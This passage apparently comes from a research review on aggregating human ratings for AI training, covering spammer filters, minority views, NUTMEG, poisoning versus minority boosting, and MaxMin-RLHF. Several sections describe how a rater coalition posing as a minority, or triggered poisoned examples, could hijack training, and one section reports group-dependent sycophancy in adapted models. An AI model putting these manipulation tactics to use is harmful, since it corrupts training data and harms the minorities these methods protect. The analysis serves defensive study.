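Comparisons between pairs of answers can hide a group entirely. Kim and colleagues point out that populations with different favourite answers can produce identical comparison data. If half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Answer B is nobody's favourite in the first population but the favourite of half the second, and a company with only pooled comparisons couldn't tell which population it was serving.

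### Filtering out known spammers

To measure how many sincere raters a filter removes, researchers need data in which they know who was sincere. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two they could use. Both still contained labels from people the original researchers had excluded as spammers for failing quality checks.

One was DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. The original researchers had identified 19 of the 123 as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom were spammers, answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale. Everyone in both datasets had answered every question.

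Fleisig and colleagues tested three ways of scoring raters, each time removing the people with the lowest scores:

- MACE estimates how often each person gives the right answer, and how that person answers the rest of the time.
- CrowdTruth combines a person's agreement with other individuals and with the group as a whole, and counts disagreement on ambiguous items less.
- Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance. Each person's score is their average with everyone else.

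A filter that removes nobody correctly classifies 85% of the people in the safety dataset and 81% of those in the survey, because most of them are sincere. On the safety data, MACE and Cohen's kappa beat that baseline only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, none of the methods did better than removing nobody.

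Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's average label after filtering with the average among sincere raters. On the survey, the gap changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, then grew. On the safety data, CrowdTruth increased the gap much faster than the other methods. All three eventually moved the labels away from sincere raters' views, and CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinion the most. The researchers therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters.

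Under that 4% limit, a filter could remove only about five of the 123 raters, so even if all five were spammers, 14 of the 19 would remain. To catch all 19, it would have to remove at least 15% of raters, well into the range where these methods did more harm than good.

### Why the spammers looked normal

Many methods assume that spammers answer at random. In these datasets, most spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out answered less randomly than sincere people. They tended to give the same answer over and over, which is a quick way to finish a paid task.

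Agreement scores can rank a spammer above sincere raters. Suppose 60% of sincere people call each conversation safe and 40% call it unsafe. A spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with a randomly chosen sincere person 60% of the time. A sincere rater who answers "safe" 60% of the time and "unsafe" 40% of the time agrees 52% of the time, and one who thinks all the conversations are unsafe agrees 40% of the time. A filter that removed raters in order from the lowest score would remove the sincere dissenter first and the spammer last.

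Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this weakness by adding artificial spammers. All three methods detected spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa failed on both datasets. MACE detected all of these spammers in the safety data but did as badly as the other two methods on the survey. Most of the survey questions had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always chose it looked highly accurate.

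Two datasets can't show how most spammers behave, and the original researchers may have misclassified some people. Coalitions also differ from spammers, who want to be paid quickly and don't care what the model learns. A coalition would have more reason to look ordinary on everything except its target, where it would look like a sincere minority, the group these filters already treat badly.

### Disagreement as error

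Minority views can also disappear when no one is filtering out bad raters. Munir and colleagues argue that the usual practice of keeping only the majority label removes these views whenever a question has no single right answer. They reject what they call the "noisy sensor" view of annotators, which treats each person as a faulty instrument measuring one true value. They also argue that high agreement scores can result from removing dissenting people or labels, and so can be poor evidence of quality.

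One study cited in the review found that 42% of experiments excluded minorities before analysis by dropping categories with few people in them. In another, changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. It therefore matters whom a company asks, though the result doesn't show which jury was right.

Some minority preferences are lost before anyone combines the labels. Munir and colleagues describe workers who guess what the client wants instead of giving their own view, because they fear losing pay if they disagree. A filter that penalises disagreement would give them another reason to guess. The labels would then look more consistent, and the company might conclude that its filter was working.

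The review makes a strong case against treating all disagreement as error, but it covers deliberate attacks much less. A company that preserves all disagreement among its raters would also be keeping any that a coalition has manufactured.

### A separate right answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is designed to remove spam while preserving disagreement between groups. It extends MACE, which assumes that every question has one right answer, by estimating a separate answer for each group. A rater who disagrees with the majority can still earn a high score by agreeing with members of their own group.

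Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority, who labelled 500 items with five labels each. As the two groups disagreed on more items, older methods got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. When spam rose from zero to 25% of labels, NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by about four percentage points on average.

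Small groups need many more labels. With 10% spam, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of raters, but a group that made up 10% needed more than 15 to reach the same accuracy. The main reason is probably that random assignment often misses small groups. With five labels per item, the chance that no member of the group judges a given item is 17% for the 30% group and 59% for the 10% group. At 15 labels, it is still 21% for the 10% group. A company can avoid much of this expense by assigning some of the work directly to members of the small group, if it knows who they are.

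On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels were better than models trained on the other labels at predicting how different groups would judge the politeness of a text. They were no better at predicting judgements of offensiveness, perhaps because people's views didn't follow the demographic categories. Ivey and colleagues also left out any group that had supplied 5% or less of the labels, so they didn't test whether the smallest minorities benefit.

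The simulated spammers answered at random, but Fleisig and colleagues found that real spammers behave differently. A coalition would be even harder to handle. If 15 of 150 raters belong to a minority, 16 dishonest accounts that claim to belong to it can outvote the real members. NUTMEG could then mistake the coalition's answers for the group's view and score the real members as unreliable. Checking people's claims would mean collecting more personal data, a drawback that Ivey and colleagues acknowledge even without an attacker. Like other methods that weight raters by reliability, NUTMEG also needs several labels per item.

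### When poison looks like a minority

Image classifiers provide the clearest measurements of this conflict. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that improve a model's performance on groups that are rare in its training data. In one task, the model had to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. A method called Just Train Twice trains one model, collects the examples that model gets wrong, and repeats them many times when training a second model. It works without information about who belongs to which group.

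The researchers then poisoned 1% of the training images by adding a trigger and a wrong label. The method selected 96.7% of the photographs of blond men for repetition, but also 99.9% of the poisoned images. The attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from repeating the poisoned images. On a smaller dataset of birds, the attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 20.4%.

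Defences had the opposite problem, because they removed examples from rare groups. One defence, EPIc, removes examples that affect training in an unusual way. On the celebrity photographs, it kept the attack's success rate near zero, but accuracy for the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented it from removing examples from rare groups. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so a company that checked only that figure would have missed the harm.

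Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, poisoned examples are very likely to be harder to learn than genuine minority examples. A method that boosts hard-to-learn examples will therefore boost the poison too. Combining a defence with a boosting method didn't solve the problem, because strong filtering removed too many minority examples for the boosting to help, and weak filtering left enough poison for the boosting to amplify.

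These experiments didn't involve ratings, but defences for preference data can have a similar weakness. Trim-K, for example, discards the most influential pairs whether or not their labels are sincere. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest comparing new data with a small trusted set that includes every group, though it may be hard to collect enough clean examples from rare groups.

### What an attacker gains by posing as a minority

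Several training methods are designed to stop a majority from deciding everything. To show why such methods might be useful, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a single reward model on labels from two simulated groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

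Their remedy starts with a separate reward model for each group. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with two groups of simulated users, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. It requires a record of which labels came from the same person, but not of that person's demographic group.

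If a company gives each group its own chatbot, an attacker who joins a small group can change only that group's version. But the attacker needs few accounts to do this, and all the harm falls on the people the system was meant to protect. Separate versions can also serve groups unequally without an attack. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four models to 13 demographic groups. With the same training budget, the models came to match some groups' opinions much better than others', and the models' tendency to agree with users changed in different ways for different groups.

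A single model can instead reproduce the spread of opinion. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, trained a model to select a view first, such as a star rating for a film, and then write an answer expressing it. Training adjusts the model to select each view in proportion to how common it is. With ordinary DPO, the model's implied rewards increasingly favoured the answers that the smallest group had rejected. The new method brought the model's spread of views closer to the target. The researchers trained only small models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on film reviews and synthetic conversations reflecting opinion in three countries.

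With this method, a coalition that supplies 10% of the ratings can expect to control about 10% of the answers. That limit is firm, but the coalition might have less influence under ordinary training, where a large honest majority can reduce it almost to zero. A company could limit the attack further by taking the target spread from a properly sampled survey instead of from the ratings. The coalition could then affect how the model expressed a view, but not how often it expressed that view.

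Max-min training protects small groups the most. It chooses the policy that maximises the reward of the worst-off group, however small that group is. On the scale from blunt to gentle, it would choose 0.5 whether 30% of people or 1% wanted a gentle answer.

| Rule | 70% want 0, 30% want 1 | 99% want 0, 1% want 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Matching the spread of opinion | 1 in 30% of answers, otherwise 0 | 1 in 1% of answers, otherwise 0 |
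| Max-min with two groups | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, this protection did little or no harm to the majority. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, ordinary training won 45–46% of comparisons judged by the smaller group's preferences. Max-min training won 56–60%, and also did slightly better than ordinary training for the larger group. But these tests used only 50 prompts and simulated users, and some preferences are easy to satisfy together, as in a smaller experiment where one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones.

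When preferences do conflict, max-min training gives an attacker the most influence. In the last column of the table, a coalition with 1% of the raters has as much influence as the other 99%, provided the algorithm recognizes it as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. If the company fixes the number of groups in advance, a coalition with very consistent ratings might take the place of a real minority, whose members would then share a reward model with the majority.

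A minimum group size would make this attack harder, but it would also exclude the smallest real groups. A company could instead guarantee each group only a limited share of influence, or protect only groups whose membership it can verify. Each option would weaken the protection that made max-min training attractive.

### When is it fair to give some raters more weight?

Giving some raters more weight than others is easiest to defend when a question has a right answer. If the question is whether a medicine is dangerous with alcohol, a rater who has answered 95% of similar questions correctly should count for more than one who guesses. People with unusual preferences need the correct answer as much as anyone else, and equal weights would make them less likely to get it.

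Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* that if competent raters are right 70% of the time and everyone else is always wrong, simple majority voting needs more than 71% of the crowd to be competent to find the truth. This is the same threshold as in the earlier voting calculation. A company that knows how accurate each rater is can do much better, because even a rater who is reliably wrong provides useful information.

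Majority voting can also magnify a prejudice that raters share. Suppose each of 11 raters independently has a 60% chance of calling a comment toxic if it mentions one group and a 40% chance if it mentions another. Each rater's gap is 20 percentage points, but the majority will call the comment toxic about 75% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second, a gap of about 50 points. Singer and colleagues proved that a large enough crowd of competent raters removes any gap that isn't present in the true answers, but their proof assumes that true answers exist.

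Questions of taste or value, such as how warm a reply should be, often have no correct answer. When they don't, a rater's "accuracy" can only mean agreement with other people. If someone agrees with the majority on 30% of such questions, the usual formula for accuracy weights gives them a weight of −0.85, so their vote for answer A would count as evidence for answer B.

Community Notes lies in between, since people can disagree about whether a factually correct note is helpful. Goyal and colleagues propose quality weights that give a rater near the top of the range about three times the influence of one near the bottom. The average weights on the two sides of the main political divide were almost equal, at 0.98 and 1.01. This is reassuring about that divide, but the comparison could miss a loss of influence among a religious or linguistic minority that doesn't line up with it.

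Weighting raters by accuracy can also favour a minority. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that volunteers with direct experience of a subject labelled data on it more accurately than paid crowdworkers. Speakers of a dialect are likely to know better than outsiders whether a phrase is an insult. But their ratings will gain weight only if the company checks answers against those of people who know the dialect. If it uses the majority's answers instead, it will count the speakers' better-informed answers as errors.

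Many ratings combine fact and value. Whether a chatbot should recommend a medicine depends on how often the medicine causes side effects and how much risk a person is willing to accept. A company could reasonably give experts more weight on the first question and every person an equal vote on the second. But it would have to ask the two questions separately, because a single thumbs-up doesn't show which one the rater was answering.
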